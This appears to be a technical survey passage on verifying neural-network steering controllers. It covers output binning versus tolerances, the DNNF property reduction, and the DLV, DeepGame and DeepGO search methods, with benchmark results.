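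The formula gives the rates of false alarms and missed violations. A harmless change (d ≤ τ) fails the test with probability d/w, and a violation with d between τ and w passes with probability 1 − d/w. Choosing w ≤ τ prevents missed violations, because two angles in the same bin then differ by less than τ, but it causes more false alarms. If w = τ and harmless changes are spread evenly between 0 and τ, the average of d/w is one half, so half of all harmless changes fail.

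For other widths, the share of harmless changes that fail is 1 − w/(2τ) if w is below τ, and τ/(2w) if it is above. With a tolerance of 2 degrees:

| Bin width | Harmless changes that fail | 3-degree changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25° | 94% | 0% |
| 1° | 75% | 0% |
| 2° | 50% | 0% |
| 4° | 25% | 25% |
| 10° | 10% | 70% |

The top row uses Michelmore and colleagues' bin width. With narrow bins, a classifier can represent an angle more precisely, but requiring the class to stay the same becomes much stricter than requiring the angle to stay within the tolerance.

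Verification makes the false alarms more frequent because it covers every input in the region. If the outputs extend a distance D on both sides of the starting angle, they fill an interval 2D wide. This interval crosses a bin boundary with probability 2D/w when D is below w/2, and always crosses one when D is larger. If w = τ and D is spread evenly between 0 and τ, three quarters of the regions that satisfy the tolerance fail the bin test.

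### Accepting the neighbouring bins

An obvious fix is to let the output move into an adjacent bin. *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025) uses such a rule while driving, though not for a proof. One set of final layers in its network outputs a steering value, and another scores 11 bins of width 0.182 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the top bin has a probability of at least 0.9, the car uses the steering value if it lies in that bin or a neighbouring one. Otherwise it steers to roughly the middle of the top bin.

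As a test for perturbations, the rule accepts every change of up to w and rejects every change of 2w or more. For changes in between, the result depends on the starting angle, and by the same reasoning as before, a change of size d passes with probability 2 − d/w. With the 10-degree bins, the move from 4.9 to 5.1 now passes. But a 19.8-degree change from −4.9 to 14.9 also passes, while a 10.2-degree change from 4.9 to 15.1 fails.

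If w = τ, no harmless change fails, but changes of almost twice the tolerance can pass. Halving the bin width to τ/2 prevents any violation from passing, but a quarter of harmless changes then fail, assuming their sizes are evenly spread. Under the original rule, half of them fail.

Accepting more neighbours, with narrower bins, further reduces the share of harmless changes that fail. With m neighbours on each side and bins of width w = τ/(m + 1), no violation passes and 1/(2(m + 1)) of harmless changes fail. Reducing that share to 5% for a tolerance of 2 degrees requires nine neighbours on each side and bins of 0.2 degrees, which would divide a steering range from −25 to 25 degrees into 250 classes.

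These errors disappear if the controller always steers to the midpoint of the highest-scoring bin. Its command can then change only by whole multiples of the bin width w, so counting bins measures the change exactly. However, the steering is less precise, because the midpoint can be up to w/2 away from the intended angle.

Even with a binned network, a tolerance is still the more natural way to compare commands. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained a version of PilotNet on steering bins of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measure confidence as the probability that the network, with weights drawn at random from a learned distribution, gives a command within a distance ε of the chosen one.

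### Why no set of classes reproduces a tolerance

Better-placed boundaries cannot solve the problem. With a tolerance τ of 5 degrees, an angle of 4 degrees is within τ of both 0 and 8, but 0 and 8 are not within τ of each other. Sharing a class is transitive, so if 4 is in the same class as both 0 and 8, then 0 and 8 are in the same class too. Any division into classes must therefore either separate two angles that are close enough or put 0 and 8 together.

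The argument also applies to bins of unequal width. It shows that an engineer can eliminate false alarms only by putting the whole steering range in one class, in which case every network passes. This is because any two angles within τ of each other must share a class, and steps no longer than τ connect any angle to any other.

Letting certain classes replace one another has the same problem. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, define "affinity robustness", which allows a classifier's answer to change within groups of classes that the engineer lists in advance. Suppose A, B and C are consecutive steering bins. If the engineer lists all three as one group to let an output in B move either way, an output in A may also move to C. If the engineer lists the pairs A–B and B–C instead, an output in B can move to at most one neighbour, because the definition fixes the permitted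 set by the ranking of scores on the original image.

The tolerance band is centred on the reference output r, so it moves from image to image, while class boundaries stay fixed. An exact conversion therefore has to encode the limits r − τ and r + τ separately for each image. A few extra layers at the end of the network can do this.

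## An exact conversion: adding layers that test the tolerance

*Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) showed how to build such layers automatically. Shriver and colleagues wanted to use adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an input that makes a classifier return a different class. These attacks are fast even on large networks, but they need a class to change, so the added layers turn the network into a classifier with two classes, "satisfied" and "violated". An input is classified as "violated" exactly when the original network's output for it breaks the requirement. They implemented this property reduction in a tool named DNNF.

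### The steering test step by step

Suppose the reference output is 3 degrees and the tolerance τ is 5 degrees. Every image in the region must then produce a steering angle y between −2 and 8 degrees.

The procedure first negates the property, because an attack searches for violations. An image violates the steering property if y < −2 or y > 8. In general, the negated property is written in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a set of inequalities that must all hold, and it becomes a separate problem with its own copy of the network. The steering property therefore produces two problems with one inequality each.

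The next step is to rewrite every inequality with the outputs on the left, a constant on the right and ≤ between them. The violation y > 8 becomes −y ≤ −8. The new inequality also includes y = 8, which is not a violation, so the constant needs a tiny correction, explained below.

A new layer then goes in front of the network. This prefix lets the attack work with numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the region. For each pixel it takes such a number z and computes

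x = l + (u − l)·z,

where l and u are the lowest and highest values the region allows for that pixel. If a pixel has the value 0.40 in the original image and may change by 0.01, then z = 0 gives 0.39, z = 0.5 gives 0.40 and z = 1 gives 0.41. Every choice of z values produces an image in the region, and every image in the region comes from some choice of z values.

Finally, a two-layer suffix follows the network. Its hidden layer has one ReLU unit for each inequality in the alternative, applied to the left side minus the right side. For −y ≤ −8, the unit computes ReLU(8 − y), which is zero when the steering angle is too large and positive otherwise. The output layer has two scores: "satisfied", which is the sum of the ReLU units, and "violated", which is always 0. An image passes only if its "satisfied" score is strictly higher.

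An angle of 7 degrees scores ReLU(8 − 7) = 1, which beats 0, so it is safe. An angle of 9 degrees scores ReLU(8 − 9) = 0, which doesn't beat 0, so it is a violation. On the lower side, y < −2 becomes y ≤ −2, and the unit computes ReLU(y + 2). Together the two problems give these results:

| Steering angle y | Upper side: ReLU(8 − y) | Lower side: ReLU(y + 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3° | 11 | 0 | violation |
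| −1° | 9 | 1 | safe |
| 3° | 5 | 5 | safe |
| 7° | 1 | 9 | safe |
| 9° | 0 | 11 | violation |

The constants in the suffix change with the reference output, unlike the boundaries of fixed bins. If the reference is 4, the limits are −1 and 9, so the suffix accepts both 0 and 8. If the reference is 0, the limits are −5 and 5, so the suffix rejects 8.

### Why the conversion is exact

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the new problems hold. If N is the original network, φ its property, and N₁ to N_k the networks with added layers, then

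N satisfies φ ⟺ for every i and every z in [0, 1]ⁿ, N_i(z)₀ > N_i(z)₁,

where n is the number of input values and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the "satisfied" and "violated" scores.

A ReLU unit in the suffix outputs zero if its inequality holds and a positive number if it doesn't. The "satisfied" score is the sum of these outputs, so it is zero exactly when every inequality in the alternative holds. Any image that violates the original property makes at least one alternative true, and the prefix can produce that image, so it appears as a violation in one of the new problems. Conversely, passing a violation of a new problem through the prefix gives an image that violates the original property.

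A successful attack on any one of the new problems therefore disproves the property, while a proof has to cover all of them. DNNF only looks for counterexamples, according to its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). The team's other tool, DNNV, passes problems to verifiers and can apply the same reduction. The version described in DNNV's *Property Reduction* has no prefix, because the verifier receives the input region separately. For verifiers that accept a numerical limit but not a comparison of classes, DNNV can instead have them check whether the "satisfied" score always stays above 0.

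The theorem applies to properties made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", including inequalities on the inputs. Shriver and colleagues checked 17 existing sets of test problems and found that the method fully covers 16. The exception is an adaptive cruise control system whose property concerns behaviour over time. They suggest a future version could handle it by unrolling the system into a sequence of steps.

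The method also restricts the shape of the input region. An L∞ region is a box, with separate limits for each pixel, so the prefix describes it fully. For other regions with flat sides, the method passes the pixel values around the network to the suffix, which checks the remaining inequalities. In principle this covers L1 regions, but an L1 region over n pixel values takes 2ⁿ linear inequalities, and the suffix needs a unit for each, which is infeasible for a camera image. The method can't handle L2 regions because their boundaries are curved. DNNF itself accepts only boxes and unions of boxes.

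### Ties and strict inequalities

An angle of 8 degrees deviates from the reference by exactly 5, which the tolerance allows. But ReLU(8 − 8) = 0, so without a correction the suffix classifies it as a violation. Shriver and colleagues fix this by replacing −8 with the largest number below it that the computer can represent. In single precision this is about −8.00000095, so the unit becomes ReLU(8.00000095 − y). An angle of 8 now gets a tiny positive score and passes, while the next representable angle above 8 scores zero and fails. No representable angle lies between them, so the test is exact for the numbers the computer uses.

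It is not quite exact for real numbers, as Shriver and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no largest real number below −8. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could prove the corrected problem even if the angle reaches 8.0000005. An engineer who wants a strict guarantee can leave the constant at 8, and a proof then shows that y is always below 8, which is slightly more than the property requires.

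A more practical hazard is that every violation is a tie. The "violated" score is always 0 and the "satisfied" score never drops below 0, so "violated" is never the higher score. Many programs return the first of two tied classes, and a tool built on one would report "satisfied" at 9 degrees. The tool has to count ties as violations. Shriver and colleagues added an explicit check for ties when they ran a tool that tries random inputs.

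A steering limit does not need the ReLU. Without it, the score 8 − y is −1 at 9 degrees, and "violated" wins. The ReLU is necessary only when an alternative has several inequalities, because otherwise a large negative value for one could cancel a positive value for another.

Rounding inside the network can easily shift the output by more than the correction to the constant. Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 competition handles such borderline cases. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits slightly, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. The organisers now rerun the network on each submitted input in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample must have y ≥ 8 and the rerun gives 7.99995, the tool gets full points because the output is within 0.0001 of the limit, but its answer does not count against another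 tool's proof.

The specification format has also become more precise about numbers. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report that the previous version did not let users state which number type a verifier should assume. The new version requires a type, such as 64-bit floating point, for each input and output, and includes strict inequalities. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced that the new version also defines separate meanings for floating-point and real-number questions.

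### Conditions on a second output or on the input

The main example in Shriver and colleagues' paper is DroNet, a drone network that takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle S and a collision probability P. The property limits steering only when a collision is unlikely:

for every image, if P ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ S ≤ 5°.

A violation is an image with P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5, or with P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5. There are again two problems, but each suffix now has two ReLU units. Leaving aside the correction for strict inequalities, the "satisfied" score for the upper side is

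ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S).

If P = 0.05 and S = 7, both units are zero and the image violates the property. If P = 0.3 and S = 7, the score is 0.2 and the image passes, because the property doesn't restrict steering when a collision is likely. If P = 0.05 and S = 4, the score is 1 and the image also passes. The same construction can express a rule that forbids sharp steering only at high throttle, which separate tolerances for steering and throttle cannot express.

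The score also guides gradient-based attacks. As long as an image is safe, the score measures how far it is from violating the property, and the attack changes the pixels to reduce the score. But the two terms have different units, and a gap of 0.2 in probability, which is large, counts the same as a gap of 0.2 degrees, which is small. As a result, an attack may mostly change the steering angle and have little effect on the probability.

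The suffix can receive the input values as well as the outputs, so the limits can depend on the input. This helps when the correct steering angle changes within the region. Suppose one input, v, moves the lane sideways by 0 to 0.5 metres, and the correct angle rises by 4 degrees per metre. The upper limit is then 8 + 4v degrees instead of a constant 8, and the unit computes ReLU(8 + 4v − y).

The taxiing-aircraft problems in the 2026 competition use a similar method, because the band allowed for the controller's output moves with the input. The input is the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings, from which a generative network produces the camera image. The older specification format couldn't relate outputs to inputs, so the designers added a connection that carries the input to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer.

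### What the attacks found

Shriver and colleagues tested the approach with five adversarial attacks and TensorFuzz, the tool that tries random inputs. They compared these six falsifiers with the four verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Each run had up to eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and one hour.

The steering problems use 50 properties from the published evaluation of Neurify, each limiting the output of a DAVE network over an L∞ region. Each property applies to both the original DAVE network, with 82,669 neurons, and the smaller version from that evaluation, with 10,277, for a total of 100 problems.

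The falsifiers found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. Those 33 all came from Neurify on the small network, where it reached the time limit on the other 17 properties. Neurify ran out of memory on the large network. Reluplex could not process convolutional layers, and Planet reached the time limit on every problem.

These totals compare how well the tools find violations, but not all of the tools do that. ERAN's method tries to prove properties and could not have found a violation. No verifier proved any of the 100 properties, though, so 18 problems remained undecided.

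The larger network slowed the attacks much less, raising the median time to find a violation from 20.2 seconds to 20.7. Most of the successes came from three related methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixels in one step and found 69 violations. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and found 74. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which found 73, also takes many steps but starts at a random point and tries again if it fails.

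The other methods' results show that a failed search is weak evidence that a network has no violations. DeepFool, another attack, found 44 violations on the small network and none on the large one, although other attacks did find violations there. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its default settings were the cause. TensorFuzz found none on either network, probably because random changes to 30,000 input values rarely produce a violation, but it was the most successful falsifier on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only five inputs. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping when one succeeds.

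The verifiers could not run on DroNet, which has over 475,000 neurons, because they did not support its residual blocks, in which a connection skips some layers and rejoins the network later. Each of the ten DroNet properties required the steering angle to stay within a certain number of degrees of 0 whenever the collision probability was in a certain range. PGD and BIM both found violations of all ten properties.

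The DroNet properties are therefore false, but this is weak evidence about how the drone flies. They cover every possible greyscale image, most of which look like static, so an image that violates them need not resemble anything a camera would record. The DAVE properties give more relevant evidence because they cover regions around particular images.

### What current tools accept

These results apply to the tools of 2021. The current competition format accepts conditions built with "and" and "or" on both inputs and outputs, so a steering tolerance or the DroNet property no longer needs conversion. Leading verifiers also support residual connections, and the 2026 problems include image classifiers with eight residual blocks and up to 3.8 million parameters. Still, no verifier could prove the ten DroNet properties, because the attacks showed they are false.

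Researchers still rewrite problems to suit existing tools. Shriver (2022), in *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks*, extended this idea from properties to rules for rewriting the networks themselves and models of their environment. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes training a network on data from a physical system and then using DNNF to search it for violations. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) presents a tool that automatically edits networks to turn complex requirements, including ones about several networks, into questions that existing verifiers accept.

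Shriver also entered a new tool, Agate, in the 2026 competition. Agate uses a similar conversion but combines all the alternatives into one network, and it can prove properties as well as search for violations. It finished last of 13 tools, partly because of a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. At the time it did not accept strict inequalities.

Roy and colleagues criticise merging several networks into one file before verification, because the verified file is then not the one that runs in the deployed system. Adding a prefix and suffix to a network has the same drawback, even when the conversion is exact, so someone has to make sure that the middle part still matches the network in the car.

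### Recovering the size of the margin

The conversion preserves whether the property holds, but not by how much it fails. If the upper limit is 8 degrees and the largest steering angle in the region is 9 degrees for one network and 30 for another, the lowest "satisfied" score on the upper side is 0 for both. When the property holds, the lowest score equals the distance to the limit, but a tool that returns only "proved" or "violated" does not report that distance.

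An engineer can recover the output margin by repeating the test with different tolerances. Let D be the largest deviation from the reference anywhere in the region. The test succeeds for every tolerance of at least D and fails for every smaller one, so bisection finds D just as it finds the input radius.

Suppose D is 3.7 degrees and the required tolerance is 5. The test succeeds at 5, fails at 2.5, succeeds at 3.75, and fails at 3.125 and 3.4375. So D is between 3.4375 and 3.75 degrees, and the margin is between 1.25 and 1.5625 degrees. If the test fails at 5, the engineer doubles the tolerance until the test succeeds, then bisects in the same way to find the negative margin.

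Only the constants in the suffix change between tests, but a verifier that starts from scratch each time repeats all its work on the original network. Tests with a tolerance close to D also tend to take longest, because the verifier has to bound the output more precisely. Counterexamples can make some tests unnecessary. If an attack finds an image that produces a steering angle of 9.2 degrees, the deviation from the 3-degree reference is 6.2 degrees, so D is at least 6.2 and smaller tolerances don't need testing.

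An incomplete verifier and a falsifier together give a range for D instead of its exact value. If the verifier proves the property for a tolerance of 4.1 degrees and the largest deviation an attack finds is 3.2 degrees, then D is between 3.2 and 4.1 degrees. If the required tolerance is 5 degrees, the margin is between 0.9 and 1.8 degrees.

Other conversions keep the margin from the start. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, add layers that produce a single number and then look for its lowest value over the region. For the steering example, the number would be

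min(8 − y, y + 2),

which is 1 at 7 degrees and −1 at 9 degrees. Its lowest value over the region is exactly the output margin. Liu and colleagues give an equivalent form with the signs reversed, where the number is max(y − 8, −2 − y), or |y − 3| − 5, and the property holds if it never exceeds 0. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the minimum form for classifiers and subtracts a required margin m from each term. In the steering test, that would be the same as reducing the tolerance by m.

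A verifier can stop once it has determined whether the lowest value is negative, so a user who wants the margin has to request the value itself. A tool that accepts only classes cannot return that value, so the user has to find the margin by bisecting on the tolerance.

### How added layers can weaken a proof

An exact conversion can still make a property harder to prove. Many verifiers calculate an interval that is certain to contain each unit's value. For a single steering angle, though, the conversion doesn't make the proof harder, because if the verifier shows that y is between 1 and 7, then 8 − y is also between 1 and 7, and the upper limit holds.

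The DroNet suffix differs because it adds two units. Suppose that, over some region, a quantity u between 0 and 1 determines both outputs, with P = u and S = 10u degrees. The drone then steers sharply only when a collision is likely. The property holds because P ≤ 0.1 implies S ≤ 1. The minimum of ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S) is 0.4, at u = 0.5.

A verifier that treats the two units separately finds that each can be zero, one when u is at most 0.1 and the other when u is at least 0.5. It adds these two lowest values, gets 0 and so cannot prove the property. A verifier that checks the original inequalities together can rule out a violation immediately, because u would have to be both at most 0.1 and at least 0.5.

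How much this matters depends on the verifier. Bunel and colleagues note that their conversion does not make the problem easier to solve, although it lets one procedure handle complicated properties. Shriver and colleagues measured how the reduction helps attacks and left its usefulness for verifiers to future work.

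## DLV: searching layer by layer for a change of class

Fixed bins and added layers both give a steering network classes, so a tool that looks for a change of class can examine it. DLV was an early attempt to search for such changes with a guarantee on networks of realistic size. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described the method in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and tested it on image classifiers. SDLV builds on the final version of their paper, which appeared in 2017.

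DLV places a finite set of points in the region and checks the class at each one, rather than following a gradient as many attacks do. The points can be images or sets of values inside the network.

### What DLV checks

At every layer, an image produces a list of numbers, one for each unit. Huang and colleagues call this list the image's activation at that layer. They build the method on four definitions:

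- A region is a set of activations around the original one. The user keeps it small enough that a person would give everything in it the same class.
- A manipulation turns one activation into another, and can stand for a scratch on the lens or a change of light. In practice, DLV adds a fixed step to some of the values or subtracts it.
- A network is safe at a point if every activation in the region leads to the same class as the original image.
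- A network is safe with respect to a set of manipulations if no sequence of them inside the region leads to a different class.

Safety with respect to manipulations concerns only the activations that the steps can reach. With a fixed step size there are finitely many of these, compared with the infinitely many involved in safety at a point.

A ladder is a sequence of manipulations that starts at the original activation and continues until the next step would leave the region. The search has to follow every permitted step from every point it reaches. The steps also have to cover the region, meaning the boxes they span leave no part of it out. For example, if two pixel values may each change up or down by as much as 0.1 and the step is 0.1, the search visits nine points, and the four squares between them fill the region.

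### The algorithm

DLV can start at the input or at any hidden layer. It then repeats four steps.

1. It chooses a region. By default, it selects the units whose values are furthest from the layer's average, up to a limit that the user sets, and keeps all other units fixed. Each selected value may move a set number of steps up or down.
2. It chooses the manipulations. Each one raises, lowers or keeps each selected value.
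3. It searches the resulting points for a change of class. For a point in a hidden layer, it also has to find an input that produces those values, and it discards the point if there is none.
4. If the class changes, it reports the input as a counterexample. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and moves to the next layer.

Each layer's region has to include everything the previous layer's region can produce, and every step in the previous layer has to correspond to a sequence of steps in the new one. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, if the network is safe with respect to manipulations in the later layer, it is also safe with respect to manipulations in the earlier one. The steps become finer from layer to layer, so a search in a deeper layer can find a change of class that an earlier search missed.

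DLV uses Z3 to find suitable regions and steps, and to trace hidden values back to an input. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Meeting the second condition exactly led to very small steps and far too much computation, so Huang and colleagues accept a sequence that matches the result of the earlier step to within a precision the user chooses.

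### When a finite search covers a continuous region

Checking only the corners of a box could miss a change of class in its interior. Huang and colleagues therefore require every manipulation to be minimal, meaning that no finer manipulation leads to an intermediate point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. Any change of class inside the box then also appears at an end point. They prove that if all manipulations are minimal and the search finds no change of class, the network is safe at every point of the region.

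With a tolerance of 2 degrees, the two-unit network from the earlier sections violates the property only for fog strengths between 0.92 and 0.98. Suppose added layers give it the classes "satisfied" and "violated", and the search starts at a strength of 0.5 with steps of 0.1. The ladder visits 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which are all "satisfied". The last step is not minimal, because half a step from 0.9 leads to 0.95, which is "violated". A search that assumes every step is minimal would wrongly declare this network safe.

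A bound on the rate of change can rule this out. This network's Lipschitz constant is 100, so there can be no violation within 0.02 of a point where the steering change is zero. Points 0.04 apart leave no gap if the change is zero at all of them. With steps of 0.04, the ladder from 0.5 reaches 0.94, where the steering changes by 4 degrees, and the search finds the violation. But a point where the change is 1.9 degrees rules out violations only within 0.001, so the search needs much finer steps around it.

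DLV does not calculate such a bound. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and they rely instead on refining the steps from layer to layer. They also point out that digital images are discrete. An 8-bit image has no values between neighbouring brightness levels, so a search in steps of one level misses no images. But if each of the 39,600 values in a 200 by 66 colour image can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^39,600 possible images, a number with nearly 18,900 digits.

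Huang and colleagues call their method sound, meaning that its counterexamples are genuine. They call it complete if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that it then finds a counterexample if any exists. A verifier is required to be sound in the sense that no counterexample exists when it reports none, and DLV meets this requirement only if the manipulations are minimal.

In their smallest experiment, DLV made this mistake and then corrected it. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units classified points as above or below a curve. The region was a square extending 1 unit in each direction from (3.59, 1.11). With a step of 1, the search checked nine points and found no change of class, although the curve crossed the square. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its units and built a new set of points there, one of which had the other class.

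### Searching only some of the values

Image networks have too many values to search exhaustively, so DLV limits how many it varies. For MNIST handwritten digits, the first layer has 21,632 values, and Huang and colleagues let DLV vary at most 150. Even if each can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are still 3^150 combinations, about 4 × 10^71.

DLV therefore divides the selected values into small groups, called features, and treats the groups as independent. With five values to a group, there are 30 groups with 3⁵ = 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in total. These are easy to check, but if the class changes only when values in two different groups move together, searching each group separately misses the change.

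DLV can combine changes from several groups using two kinds of search. A single-path search changes the groups in one fixed order, starting with the most prominent. A multi-path search tries different orders and can find counterexamples closer to the original image. In one test, the multi-path search made the network classify an image of a 7 as a 3 with a smaller change than a competing attack found. DLV uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample orders instead of trying them all, favouring those that have worked well so far. The guarantee for the multi-path search holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If either search stops early without finding a counterexample, the network may still be unsafe.

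Limiting how many values the search can change also shrinks the region that a "safe" verdict covers. A slight change to an image usually alters a large share of the values in the first layer, but the search varies only 150 of them. Most images near the original therefore produce activations outside the searched region. This is a serious weakness for a steering network, where the property is supposed to cover all images within some distance of a camera frame.

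### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. In the three experiments below, each selected value could increase or decrease by 1 in a single step.

| Images | Network parameters | Starting layer | Values varied, at most | Time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 600,810 | 1 | 150 | up to several minutes |
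| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | 1 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 138,357,544 | 2 | 20,000 | not reported |

For most of the digits, DLV found a change of class by altering fewer than 100 values in the first layer. When limited to altering 40 values, it reported some images safe at every layer from the first onwards.

The ImageNet network was VGG16, then a leading image classifier. Its second layer has 3,211,264 values. For one photograph of a street sign, altering 6,346 of them changed the class to "bird house". For another, DLV considered changes to 20,000 values, found no counterexample and reported it safe, but that verdict covers changes to only 0.6% of the layer.

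On German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. It took seconds to alter an 80 speed limit sign, which the network then classified as a limit of 30 with 99% confidence.

To compare DLV with attacks, Huang and colleagues ran a single-path search on 500 random MNIST images. The share of images for which it found a counterexample depended heavily on how many values it could vary:

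| Values varied, at most | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|
| 75 | 52.3% |
| 150 | 79% |
| 450 | 98% |

At least 45.7% of the images therefore had no known counterexample at a limit of 75 but had one at 450. The fast gradient sign method found counterexamples for 97.2% of the images with its largest perturbation. JSMA, an attack that alters the most influential pixels one by one, found them for 99% and needed smaller changes than DLV or the fast gradient sign method. DLV took one to two minutes per image.

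These experiments show that DLV could find counterexamples in large networks at a time when constraint-based verifiers handled about 300 ReLU units, but they are much weaker evidence that it could prove anything about an image. Huang and colleagues did not establish minimality for any of the image networks, so DLV worked there as a falsifier. They also acknowledge that verification time grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes verification impractical for larger images.

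Liu and colleagues included a simplified DLV in their survey of verification algorithms. Their version samples each hidden unit separately. It reports that a property holds only if interval bounds on the output already prove it, and uses the layer-by-layer search only to find counterexamples.

### Turning the search into a game

Some of DLV's developers later used a bound on the rate of change to justify the step size. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) searched for the distance from an image to the nearest one with a different class, which is the classifier's counterpart of the input radius. Their tool, DeepGame, searches only among input images and lets each pixel value change in steps of size s.

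Suppose an image has n values, its top class leads the next by a score of g, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of L2 distance. No image within g/K of it can then have a different class. The centre of a grid cell is s√n/2 from the corners, and no point in the cell is further than that from its nearest corner. The grid therefore hides nothing if, at every grid point,

s ≤ 2g/(K√n).

For an MNIST image, where n = 784, a lead of g = 0.5 and K = 10 limit the step s to at most 0.0036, slightly less than one brightness level. If the step condition holds at every grid point, the distance DeepGame would find by searching the whole grid exceeds the true distance by at most s√n/2. But close to a class boundary, g can be almost zero, which makes the condition hard to meet.

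DeepGame organises the search as a game between two players. The first picks a group of pixels, and the second picks a pixel in that group and changes it by one step. If the two cooperate, the shortest route to a change of class gives the distance to the nearest counterexample. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already used this game, with Monte Carlo tree search to look for counterexamples. Wu and colleagues added a second search that calculates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample.

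In principle, the two results converge on the true distance. For one MNIST image, DeepGame found its nearest counterexample at an L2 distance of 2.84 but could guarantee safety only within 0.012. Changing a single pixel by just over three brightness levels exceeds that radius. An iteration of the search for the guaranteed radius took minutes at first and could later take hours. The gap between the two results widened as Wu and colleagues let DeepGame change more of the image.

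Wu and colleagues compared how well several tools find counterexamples on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, leaving out those the network already misclassified. DeepGame changed 6.1 pixels on average and took 4 seconds, compared with 13 pixels and 181 seconds for DLV. However, they used a faster search for this test that does not guarantee the distance. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) also measures distance by the number of changed pixels, but calculates bounds for a whole set of test images at once.

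### Searching for the largest and smallest output

Verifying a steering network doesn't require classes if the search can find the network's most extreme angles directly. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduces DeepGO, a tool that finds the range of any real-valued output over a box of inputs, provided the output's rate of change is at most some constant K.

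With a single input, the method is simple. If DeepGO has evaluated the network f at two neighbouring points a and b, the output between them can't exceed

(f(a) + f(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2.

This is the height at which a line rising from the first point with slope K meets a line falling to the second with slope −K. The lines for all neighbouring pairs form a saw-tooth curve that lies on or above the network's output. DeepGO next evaluates the network at the input below the highest peak and uses the result to replace that tooth with two lower ones. It stops when the highest peak is close enough to the largest output found so far. A mirrored version finds the smallest output.

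In the two-unit network, K is 100. The steering change is 0 at both ends of the fog range, so the first tooth is 50 degrees high. Evaluating the middle gives 0 again and lowers the limit to 25 degrees. After 17 evenly spaced evaluations, the largest change found is 3.75 degrees, at a fog strength of 0.9375, and no tooth is higher than 5 degrees. One of the highest teeth is at 0.95, and evaluating the network there gives exactly 5 degrees. Eighteen evaluations therefore determine the largest change exactly, which also gives the output margin for any tolerance.

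The proof depends on knowing K. DeepGO can estimate it during the search by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplying it by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true value as the points fill the range. But the search can stop long before that, so DeepGO is not sound when it uses an estimated K. In the two-unit network, the first two evaluations both give 0, so the estimated K is 0 and the saw-tooth curve is flat. Applied literally, the rule would end the search there, and DeepGO would report that fog never changes the steering.

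The larger obstacle is the number of inputs. DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting the searches, so each time it tries a value for the first input, it has to solve the problem for all the remaining ones. If every search took 17 evaluations, eight inputs would require 17⁸, or about 7 billion. Ruan and colleagues describe a way to share work between the nested searches, but the amount of computation still depends on how many inputs vary.

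The running time depends much less on the size of the network, since DeepGO only has to evaluate it. On six small networks with two inputs, DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds on a laptop. It took 1.8 seconds on the one with 1,000 neurons, while SHERLOCK, a tool that calculates output ranges by solving constraints, had taken almost 8 minutes on a more powerful computer.

Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, letting eight chosen pixels take any value from black to white. In one example, the network's confidence that an image was a 0 stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no change to those eight pixels could alter the class. The same calculation for a steering network would give a range of angles. But a DAVE-2 image has thousands of times as many values as those eight pixels, so DeepGO could cover only a small patch of it or a disturbance with few parameters,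 such as the strength of fog.

### What has become of these methods

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) groups DLV, DeepGame and DeepGO together and presents them as able to work with large networks. That advantage applied mainly to evaluating the networks. The number of inputs remained a problem, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes DLV as especially helpful for networks with relatively few inputs. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still uses DeepGO's nested search, along with its estimate of K from sampled slopes.

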